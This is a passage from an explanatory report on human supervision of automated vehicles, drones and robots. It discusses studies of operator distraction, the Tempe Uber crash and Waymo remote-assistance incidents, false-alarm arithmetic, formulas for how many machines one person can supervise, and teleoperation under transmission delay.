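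*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment and describes its best performers in more detail. The winner was at least partly attentive for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1% less, because he switched back to the vehicles often enough to help when needed. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. The experiment showed that some people could look away a great deal and still do well. It did not compare people who had distractions with people who had none, so it does not establish that people perform better with a little distraction, as MIT News reported.

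If the runner-up did well because of this habit, a machine might be able to teach it to others. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested this idea in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Nine students each did two four-hour sessions, one of them with doorbell-like chimes meant to draw their attention back in cycles. The chimes made no significant difference to scores or attention. Some participants found them confusing because they were already looking at the screen when the chime sounded. The students were also unusually attentive, and were distracted for only 12% of the time. The least attentive student did follow the rhythm of the chimes and scored above average in that session, but one person's result is weak evidence for a design.

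The runner-up could look away because his vehicles took an hour to cross a map. A supervisor of a slow survey vehicle may be able to do the same, but on a road, looking away for a few seconds may be too long.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was driving itself along a dry, lit street shortly before ten at night when it hit a woman walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The supervisor (the "operator" in the investigation) sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. About 19 minutes into the drive, she was watching a video on her phone.

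The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was looking at the phone. It also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months before the crash Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two. The Uber unit running the tests also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

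The car did not make up for the operator's inattention. According to investigators' findings reported by Smart Cities Dive, its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, and each change upset its prediction of where she was going. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the collision. Someone watching the road would probably have had time to brake, but 1.2 seconds would have left almost no chance for someone who looked up only when an alarm sounded.

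The Tempe crash is closer to Hart's experiment, in which people with little to do found something else to do, than to the vigilance decrement it is often used to illustrate. Mackworth's volunteers missed signals while watching for them, but the Tempe supervisor missed the pedestrian because she was not looking. In both Tempe and Hart's experiment, the designers relied on people to stay attentive to a job that did little to hold their attention. Even if Uber had banned phones more effectively, a supervisor could still have daydreamed.

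Employers can also give the watcher duties beyond watching. In CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), safety operators in Singapore reject the idea that they "sit there and do nothing". Their responsibilities include giving feedback on how the vehicle performs, which should help keep them involved, provided it doesn't take their eyes off the road.

### The machine that never asks

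The usual alternative to constant watching is to have the machine call for help, but the Tempe crash shows the weakness of that too. The software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote supervisor waiting for a call would have received it too late or not at all.

A machine can fail to call for help in two ways. The part that detects faults may have broken, as when the search robot in the Australian experiment stood still with a motor fault until its supervisor happened to check it. Or the software may be confidently wrong. For example, a car that misclassifies a person as a plastic bag detects no problem to report. Extra sensors may help with the first problem. The second is harder because the same software often both makes the mistake and controls whether an alert is sent, so an independent check has to use different information or a different method.

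Some events also happen too quickly for the car to call a supervisor. In Santa Monica, a driverless Waymo taxi travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote supervisor in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. Under this arrangement, the car has to avoid the collision without human help, and the supervisor deals with the consequences.

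Even a well-timed request for help can get a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo taxi correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. It asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A supervisor in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles, presumably with people at the wheel, also passed the bus. The investigation is still preliminary and does not explain the supervisor's mistake.

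### Why most alarms can be false

Designers can reduce missed calls by having the machine request help at the slightest uncertainty, but the downside is easy to underestimate.

Suppose a detector checks a machine once a minute. Faults occur in 1% of these periods. The detector catches 95% of them, and it also gives a false alarm in 5% of the periods in which nothing is wrong. In 10,000 periods:

- 100 contain a fault, which produces 95 real alarms and five faults that nobody hears about.
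- 9,900 contain no fault, which produces 495 false alarms.

The supervisor therefore gets 590 alarms, of which 95 are real. That is about 16%, from a detector that most people would call 95% accurate. In general, if faults occur in a proportion p of periods, and the detector has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the proportion of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

False alarms outnumber real ones because periods without a fault are 99 times as common as periods with one. Even if the detector caught every fault, the proportion of real alarms would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. But designers often cut false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, and then it misses more faults. If detection fell to 80%, 45% of alarms would be real, but the detector would miss 20 faults in 10,000 periods instead of five.

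As a machine becomes more reliable, each alarm is less likely to be real unless the fault detector improves too. If faults become ten times rarer and the detector stays the same, fewer than 2% of alarms are real, and the supervisor may hear almost nothing but false alarms.

In an eight-hour shift, the original detector would sound about 28 times, and about 24 of those alarms would be false. A new supervisor has roughly a 42% chance that her first five alarms are all false. Checking a false alarm wastes her effort, while ignoring it saves her a couple of minutes. Even a careful supervisor could wrongly conclude that alarms aren't worth checking, because nearly everything she has seen supports that conclusion.

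Whether the operator should respond to an alarm depends on how much harm or delay a missed fault would cause. If checking takes two minutes and 16% of alarms are real, checking is worthwhile when ignoring a real fault would lose more than about 12 minutes. If the robot might only take a slightly longer route, she may be right to ignore the alarm. If it might hit somebody, she has to check every time. But she learns from the alarms she gets, so dozens of harmless ones influence her more than a serious accident she has never seen.

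An alarm that shows why it went off is easier to respond to, since the operator may be able to dismiss it in five seconds instead of two minutes. Separate signals for "look when you can" and "act now" help for the same reason. A display can also show people when to leave the machine alone. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary human intervention in an automated vehicle.

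### What the robotaxi companies told the Senate

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how remote staff help their automated vehicles. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, advise a truck when it requests help. The company says a truck that gets no answer should still be safe, because it can make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. In their replies, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla describe similar arrangements for their taxis, though these differ in who watches and how far a person can take over.

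| Company | What its supervisors do between requests | Most direct control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Wait in a shared pool, without continuously monitoring any car | Prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, but stay out of a car's decisions until it asks | Suggest a path, which the car may refuse |
| Tesla | Watch a queue of help requests, and connect only when software assigns one | Drive the car at up to 10 mph as a last resort |

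Waymo was the most emphatic. In its letter, it rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight throughout, and says that its "Remote Assistance agents" answer a question, usually within seconds, and return to the pool. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, which would be too few to watch every car continuously. Zoox's position is less clear. It told the Senate that its "TeleGuidance tacticians" monitor the robotaxis, but also that they are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help. They may be monitoring the fleet as a whole, which is a much lighter job than looking for hazards in front of each car.

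Waymo also said that its cars ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. To supervisors, these requests resemble false alarms, since most turn out not to need a person. A cautious car is better than one that never asks, but supervisors may learn that the car usually copes and take less care with a request that does need them. None of the companies published figures that would show whether this happens. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Markey, criticizes all seven for refusing to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

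The type of request changes as the machines improve. According to Motional's reply, help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. If the machines learn the common problems first, supervisors will get the kind of leftover tasks that Bainbridge described.

The companies' working conditions seem designed more for watching than for waiting. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with limits on conversation and personal devices. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, keeps phones out of reach and requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo bans personal devices on the operations floor but lets people log out whenever they are tired, and the system passes their work to someone else. These rules remove the temptation that mattered in Tempe, but they don't give people anything to do in quiet periods. The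 behavior of Hart's volunteers suggests that people left without work will invent some.

The companies all say that the car is in charge and can refuse unsafe advice. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects to the conclusion that remote staff therefore have no responsibility for safety. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he points out that someone who decides whether a car may pass a stopped school bus is doing part of the driving. The Austin incident supports his view. The car could have rejected the answer, but it had requested help because it was uncertain, and it had no better information with which to overrule the person. A car's ability to refuse advice is more useful when it can detect the danger itself, such as a cyclist in its path.

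### Warning people early, and keeping them out of some jobs

If a car is already stuck when it asks for help, the supervisor has to work out the scene from scratch. North Carolina State University's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* describes current systems as mostly reactive, with people stepping in after the vehicle has flagged a problem. A group led by Jing Feng, a psychologist at the university, proposes proactive remote operation, in which supervisors would receive more information about the system and follow it more closely so that they could anticipate trouble and respond faster.

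The proposal draws on research into alertness and driving, but the group has not tested it. Closer monitoring could bring back the vigilance problem that waiting for requests was meant to avoid. It also limits how many vehicles one person can handle. Feng says that people monitor two vehicles very well but do significantly worse with four. The group also says it is still an open question how long a shift can last before people lose focus.

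Early warnings from the system could limit watching to the minutes when it is most useful, but the further ahead the system looks, the less certain it can be, and the more of its warnings will be false alarms. Early warnings are likely to work best where the trouble has a known place or time. A car approaching a school at the start of the day, or a submarine nearing a charted wreck, can alert its supervisor without making a difficult prediction. The system can't give early warning of a cyclist swerving, so the vehicle has to deal with that itself.

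The Coventry University review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell, Medojevic and colleagues, May 2026) criticises the assumption that a remote supervisor can simply replace the safety driver in an automated vehicle. Some commercial plans would have one person supervise more than 30 vehicles. The researchers argue that the remote job is fundamentally different because delays, unreliable connections and divided attention leave people with a poorer grasp of the situation, a higher workload and less ability to step in on time. They want designers and regulators to ask under what conditions remote operation is appropriate, not only whether it is technically possible, and to restrict or avoid some roles.

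The review summarizes existing research and reports no new trial, so it can't show how often a particular service would fail. Its argument is strongest against requiring someone to watch from a distance and prevent a crash within seconds. The supervisor in Tempe had a direct view and a brake pedal, and she still didn't prevent the crash. Moving her to an office would have added a delay and taken away the feel of the road. The argument is weaker against having someone answer requests from a car that has already stopped safely, although the school bus case shows that this job also needs care.

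The choice depends largely on how long the machine can stay safe after something goes wrong, compared with how long a person takes to notice, understand and act. A supervisor can leave a survey vehicle to call for help if it has a good fallback state and someone also checks for the faults it can't detect. If harm can follow within a second or two, neither a remote watcher nor a remote helper will be quick enough, so the machine has to handle the danger alone. If it can't do that reliably, it isn't ready to work without someone on board.

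## Work out how many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor who only has to respond when a machine needs help has time to supervise other machines. Much of the commercial case for driverless taxis and delivery drones depends on this, since a company that needs one supervisor per vehicle still needs as many people as it would with drivers. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one supervisor can keep working acceptably.

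### The basic formula

In the simplest case, fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back to acceptable work once she attends to it.

Suppose every machine has a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes. After the supervisor has dealt with one machine, it works alone for 10 minutes, which is long enough for her to spend 2 minutes on each of five others. Then the original machine needs her again. She can therefore run six machines, and in general:

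fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the formula in this way and present it as an upper bound. They assume that the machines take turns and that they are identical and independent, meaning that no machine can do another's job or affect another's performance.

Even if they do, six machines leave the supervisor no slack. Each one needs 2 minutes of her time in every 12, so together they take all 12. She can't write up a fault, talk to a colleague or recover from a call that overran. The share of her time that N machines take up, called utilisation, is

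N × IT / (NT + IT)

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that several studies have found that people perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. By that limit, the supervisor in the example should have four machines, which keep her busy 67% of the time. A fifth would raise that to 83%.

For a fleet of different machines, Crandall and colleagues use a test instead of a single number. The supervisor must be able to attend to all the other machines within each machine's neglect time. Suppose she has an underwater vehicle (NT 30 minutes, IT 3), a pipe-crawling robot (NT 10, IT 2) and a drone (NT 4, IT 1). The first two take 5 minutes together, which is longer than the drone's neglect time, so the team fails the test even though the three machines would keep her busy less than half the time.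 She could avoid the problem by returning to the drone after attending to each of the others. The test is therefore a little too strict for someone who can choose the order of her work, but it does show that the drone is the machine to worry about.

### Where the two times come from

A robot's neglect time varies with the setting, the controls and how much decline in performance the supervisor will accept. Crandall and colleagues measured it with 40 students who guided simulated robots through mazes. Some steered with a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some gave it a series of points to visit. Between turns with one robot, the students had to guide a second robot or do two-digit sums, which forced them to neglect the first robot for a set time.

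After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with a list of points was still working at about 40% of its capacity, while robots under the other two arrangements had stopped or nearly stopped making progress. Robots needed help sooner in mazes with more clutter and junctions. A planner who demands better performance must accept a shorter neglect time and therefore fewer robots per person, so a claim about fan-out is incomplete unless it states the level of performance required.

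The researchers then tried the same method with a real robot in a condemned building, using Tetris as the distraction. The list of points again held up better under neglect, but its advantage was less complete than in the simulator because errors in the robot's estimate of its own position caused it to misplace the points. Times measured in a simulator may therefore make a robot look more capable than it is.

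They also tested whether these measurements could predict how well a team would perform. Using data from 13 people, they forecast how long another 24 would take to collect nine targets with three simulated robots. The forecasts were mostly close, but in the most complex mazes with the simplest controls, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had placed the robots in different parts of the maze, ignored any robot with no target nearby and worked with the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any target, which meant the robots were not truly independent. A supervisor of delivery robots might do the same by giving a stuck robot's next job to another one.

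### Adding the time that machines spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that a machine gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Adding a one-minute wait to each interaction in the original example reduces fan-out to 10/3 + 1, or about 4.3, so one person can supervise four machines instead of six.

In this formula, waiting time includes the time a machine spends in a queue while the supervisor is busy with another, and the time it waits because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. The machine also waits while she works out what is wrong and chooses a solution, but the formula counts that as interaction time.

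Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated military drones. Participants had to change the drones' plans in response to 7 unexpected events in one half-hour session and 13 in another. On average, each participant had 35 seconds of queueing and 264 seconds in which a drone needed attention while the participant was idle. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

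Including these waits in the formula lowered estimated fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with software that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to reschedule them. People who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected their four drones and could not control them effectively. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The pattern is still useful to designers, because a clear alert would shorten the largest part of the waiting, while faster controls would not.

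The revised formula has its own weakness, because waiting time depends partly on the number of machines. More machines form a longer queue, so a wait measured with four drones doesn't apply to a supervisor with ten. The formula also counts waiting as a use of the supervisor's time, but a queued machine takes none of her time until she reaches it. The wait harms the machine's work instead. Cummings and Mitchell say they meant the formula to set an upper limit, not to predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control, so a planner can use it to reject an ambitious number but shouldn't use it to approve one.

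### Why averages mislead

Calls from machines come at irregular intervals. Four machines that each call every 12 minutes on average will sometimes all be quiet for 10 minutes and then all call within the same minute. The supervisor can't use the quiet period to handle calls that haven't come yet.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much this matters. If calls arrive at random, independently of each other, and each takes the same time to answer, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a call is

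u × IT / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is her utilisation. For calls that take 2 minutes, the results are:

| Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute |
| 67% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 19 minutes |

Raising the share of time a supervisor is busy from 50% to 67% adds a minute to each machine's wait, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds ten. Calls that vary in length make the waits longer still. The supervisor's idle time keeps the queue short, though a manager who sees her idle for a third of her shift may be tempted to give her more machines.

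Sharing calls between supervisors greatly shortens waits. If ten supervisors each have their own machines and are busy 80% of the time, callers wait 4 minutes on average. If all the calls go into one queue and whoever is free takes the next, the average wait falls to well under half a minute. All ten are often busy at once, but when they are, one of them finishes a call every 12 seconds on average. But the person who answers may know nothing about the machine or what it was doing, so each call may take longer.

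A shared pool of operators also works only if the machines' problems are unrelated. If a storm or blackout makes all the machines request help at once, requests can arrive faster than the pool can answer them.

### An invented fleet of 3,000 cars

Suppose a company has 3,000 cars on the road and 70 supervisors on duty, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The supervisors can answer 140 requests a minute between them.

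On an ordinary day, each car sends one request for help an hour. That makes 50 requests a minute across the fleet, enough to keep 25 supervisors busy. The other 45 are spare, and a manager could easily conclude that the company has too many supervisors.

Then something makes each car request help every 15 minutes. Requests rise to 200 a minute, 60 more than the supervisors can answer, so the backlog at first grows by 60 cars a minute. If waiting cars stay put and send no new requests, the backlog levels off when about 900 cars are waiting or getting help, each for more than six minutes, and the other 2,100 are driving.

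The supervisors go from comfortable to overwhelmed with little warning. They can keep up as long as each car requests help no more than about once every 21 minutes. An unusual event may also make each request harder to answer. If answers take a minute instead of 30 seconds, the number of stationary cars levels off at about 1,950 instead of 900. Trouble in a single city can overwhelm the supervisors too. If 800 cars there each request help every five minutes, they make 160 requests a minute, more than the entire pool can answer, and cars in other cities also have to wait.

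The fleet and staff sizes in this example are the ones Waymo gave in February 2026. The request rates and the 30 seconds are invented, because Waymo does not publish its own figures. Dividing 3,000 cars by 70 supervisors gives about 43 cars each, but some of the cars may have been charging or parked, and no one has shown that 43 is a safe number.

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey also describes a less flexible pool than the invented one. About half the supervisors work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. They hold different levels of certification, and each request goes only to someone certified for that type. Only a senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing, so the most urgent work in an emergency falls to fewer than 70 people. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many staff it needs, which is a sensible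 way to plan for ordinary days. It also says its cars ask for help less often per mile than they used to.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that licenses robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

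Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also ask a supervisor to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo, this caused no notable problems in the first hours of the outage. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and started to park its cars or call them back.

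The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, or nearly two for each car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had refused to give this number at a hearing in early January. When Waymo later released it, the company said that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or others had to fetch the rest, which would be up to 64 cars.

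Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It says the requests came from confirmation checks that Waymo had introduced out of caution when its service was new, and that these checks had worked in smaller outages. Having cars check when in doubt was manageable with a small fleet, but with hundreds of cars in the dark area, it produced more requests than people could answer, even if no car malfunctioned.

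The city's records show what the delays meant on the street. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, count 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the Saturday before. Among them:

- A stationary Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. City staff rang Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
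- Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher who rang the hotline at 5:43 pm was still on hold ten minutes later.
- Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven of the incidents, and held one up for 41 minutes.

Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to the hotline, on a day when they had 40% more emergency calls than usual. One of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, which the city needed to report the cars.

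SFMTA warns that these records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Its staff were busy with emergencies and probably missed many incidents. The public may also have been quicker to report the cars than on the previous Saturday, so the comparison doesn't prove that they caused seven times as much trouble as usual. The individual delays are better evidence, because dispatchers recorded the times as part of their normal work.

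### Was it the staffing, the software or the decision to carry on?

The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

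The timing supports him, since by Waymo's own account almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. City records also show that the most reports came in between 6 pm and 8 pm, after the service had stopped taking passengers. Even after new trips stop, cars returning to the depot may have to cross dark junctions. At the March hearing, which The Voice of San Francisco covered, Waymo's staff said that the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had been too optimistic, and that they had not wanted to abandon passengers mid-journey. Both reasons are understandable, but they are likely to apply in the next emergency too.

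In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary written soon after the event, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the order in which a company answers requests could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the stationary robotaxis were blocking others. A supervisor who answered requests in the order they arrived could tell a blocked car to go while the car in front of it was still waiting for an answer, and might not notice if they saw only one car at a time. Smith was speculating about the cause, and Waymo has not said how it ordered the requests, but any company with a shared queue has to deal with this problem.

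Smith also questioned whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached a safe fallback state. This may be the most important point for working out fan-out. If the waiting cars had pulled over to the kerb, a ten-minute queue would have inconvenienced few people besides their passengers.

Waymo's main remedy reduces the number of questions. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there have less need to ask about each dark traffic light, and a sudden rise in such requests triggers an internal alert. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's governing board, said at the hearing that Waymo also needed a workforce that could expand in an emergency. The invented fleet suggests that when the cause is familiar, reducing questions helps more than adding people, since doubling the staff would only double the number of answers. But this works only for causes that someone has anticipated,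 and marking an area as blacked out would not have helped in two other cases. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

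### When the number of machines hardly matters

Research on delivery drones appears to contradict the idea that more machines mean more work. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a joint project of Oregon State University and the drone delivery company Wing, tested pilots in Wing's simulator. Each pilot supervised drones over the Dallas area in two one-hour sessions, one with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air at a time and the other with a target of 80 to 100. In both sessions, the pilots had to deal with nearby crewed aircraft and a change to bad weather.

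Tripling the number of drones did not significantly change pilots' overall workload, which the researchers estimated from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and other signs. Workload generally stayed within the range they classed as normal, and pilots kept a good understanding of the situation. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that adding aircraft harms a pilot's performance.

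That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. With only six pilots, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Every pilot did the session with more drones second, and familiarity with the simulator and the tasks could have hidden some extra work. The researchers also chose conditions they expected to have little effect, as a baseline for a later study of factors that might matter more, such as the size of the area and how densely the drones fill it.

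Even so, the result is plausible, because of what the pilots had to do. Wing's drones fly their routes and respond to most problems without help. The pilot watches the airspace and the weather and can pause the operation if necessary. One approaching aeroplane or one storm is a single problem, whether there are 30 drones in the air or 90. If a fleet has N machines, a supervisor's workload can be divided into two parts:

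time per hour = N × (time spent on each machine) + (time spent on things that affect the whole fleet)

Wing's pilots probably spent close to zero time on each drone, so N made little difference. The people in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had to replan the drones' missions one by one, so they spent much more time on each. The fan-out formula is consistent with both results, because a machine that almost never needs individual attention has a very long neglect time, and the formula then allows a very large fleet. The Wing study does refute a universal limit, such as a rule that nobody can supervise more than ten aircraft of any kind.

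The experiment did not include a fault that made dozens of drones need separate decisions at once, which would be the hardest test of Wing's arrangement. San Francisco's robotaxis also needed little individual attention until a power outage.

The same division can be applied to MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned cargo ships that ran from 2012 to 2015 and planned for one supervisor on shore to monitor six ships. By the basic formula, each ship must manage alone for at least five times as long as it takes the supervisor to deal with one. This is fairly easy in the open ocean, where a ship may hold its course for hours, but much harder if two of the six are entering busy harbours while a third has an engine fault. Planners can use timetables to avoid giving one person several arrivals at once, but they can't plan when a ship will lose power.

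Regulators have to decide whether to limit the number of machines at all. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed a rule known as Part 108 for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. It would create a formal supervisory role, called a "flight coordinator", and limit delivery companies to 100 active drones if they use the simpler of two forms of approval. The rule was still under review on 3 December 2026. Limiting a company's fleet keeps the worst case smaller, but it doesn't determine how many drones each person supervises, since a company with 100 drones might have ten people on duty or one.

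### Planning for the day they all call

The planner needs to calculate how many machines one person can supervise on an ordinary day, and do a separate calculation for the worst day. For ordinary days, the planner can measure neglect and interaction times in realistic conditions, including the time it takes to notice a problem, and then keep utilisation below about 70%.

For the worst day, suppose that all of a supervisor's N machines call at the same moment. The last one has to wait while she deals with all the others, which takes (N − 1) × IT. If a machine can wait safely for a time S, then

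N ≤ S / IT + 1

This is the fan-out formula again, with the time a machine can safely wait in place of its neglect time. These times can be very different. A robotaxi may drive for an hour without help, but if it stops in a junction, it may endanger others within a minute. With a safe wait of one minute and 30 seconds per answer, one supervisor can cover only three such cars. A company with 800 of them in one city would need 267 supervisors on duty.

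No company is likely to pay for that, and it doesn't have to if it can change the other numbers in the formula. If the cars can reach the kerb by themselves and wait there for half an hour, the formula gives 61 cars per supervisor, so 14 people could cover all 800. A single instruction to every car in an area can also replace hundreds of separate answers, if the situation is the same for all of them.

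The company can also decide in advance when to stop accepting trips, so that nobody has to argue about it during the emergency. In the invented fleet, 70 supervisors answer 140 requests a minute, so once 140 cars are waiting, the next one will wait for a minute. If a car should block a junction for no more than a minute, the company has to stop accepting trips well before the queue reaches 140, because the cars already on the road will keep sending requests until they are parked.

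## Fit the controls to delay and lost contact

Even a supervisor with nothing else to do can respond too late if the link is slow. If she steers the machine as though she were sitting in it, her corrections will be based on where it used to be. She needs controls that suit the delay, and the machine needs a safe action to take when the link fails.

### Moving and waiting

In the early 1960s, engineers who hoped to work on the Moon by remote control suspected that a delay of a few seconds would make it impossible to use a mechanical hand. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963), people picked up a small block with a simple device that could slide in two directions and grip. The delay between moving the control and seeing the result was zero, 1, 2.1 or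 3.2 seconds.

Such a delay can make people overcorrect. An operator moves the control to the right, sees nothing happen and moves it further. Three seconds later the hand shoots past the block, so she pulls it back, again too far. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most people avoided this without being told how. They used what engineers call the move-and-wait strategy, making a move and then stopping to see where the hand had ended up before making the next one.

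The strategy makes the work slow but predictable. If a job takes a time T₀ without delay and needs N waits, the round-trip latency is D, and the person takes a time r to react after each wait, the total is roughly

T = T₀ + N × (D + r)

A hypothetical job takes 6 seconds without delay and needs 12 waits. With a round trip of 3.5 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it takes about 50 seconds. Halving the delay would reduce the total to 29 seconds, and halving the number of waits would reduce it to 28. A designer can't speed up a radio signal to the Moon but can often reduce the number of waits.

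Ferrell's device was much simpler than a working robot arm. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Black created a 3.5-second delay by running one videotape through two recorders, with the second playing back what the first had recorded. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, 360 times in all. All three adopted move-and-wait without being told to. The delay made the jobs take about ten times as long, and the average time rose linearly with the number of waits.

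Most of the extra time went on precise work. The students carried an object across the table in a few large movements, but lining it up took many small ones, each followed by a wait. Without the delay, they had judged depth on the flat screen by moving the object quickly back and forth until it looked right. The delay made this impossible. Their hands also drifted while they waited, since even breathing moved the control, so Black recommended a brake to hold it still. The students couldn't feel what the gripper touched, so they sometimes pressed it so hard against the table that it stuck, and wasted several moves before they realised.

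Move-and-wait works only if the scene stays still while the operator waits. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, tested delayed control with and without time pressure. Twelve men guided a robot arm through a ring of small gates, with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds. At their own pace, they generally took longer as the delay grew, but their errors showed no clear trend. With a 90-second limit and beeps to keep them moving, they made more errors as the delay grew, though the increase was statistically significant only among the more experienced men.

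### What the delay costs on a road

A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 6.7 metres, more than its own length, while a signal makes a half-second round trip. If the remote driver also needs a second to react, the car travels 20 metres before the brakes come on. A signal to the Moon and back takes about 2.6 seconds at the speed of light, and Black gave five to six seconds for a route through relay satellites. For Mars, the round trip ranges from about 6 to 44 minutes, depending on where the planets are.

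The network is only part of the delay. In Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), *Driving Through the Network*, 25 people drove a simulated car from a remote driving station. The time from a turn of the steering wheel to its result on the screen was about 413 milliseconds before the researchers added any delay, even though the video system ran on a single computer. Cameras, video compression and screens all take time, so a planner has to measure the whole loop.

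The researchers then added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay, which brought the loop's total to roughly 500 to 700 milliseconds, and sent the video at a low or a moderate data rate. People coped fairly well on average. With the longer delay and the moderate data rate, their speed stayed within 2 kilometres an hour of the best case, which had no added delay and a much higher data rate. The researchers could not establish that speed stayed within that margin with the longer delay and the low data rate.

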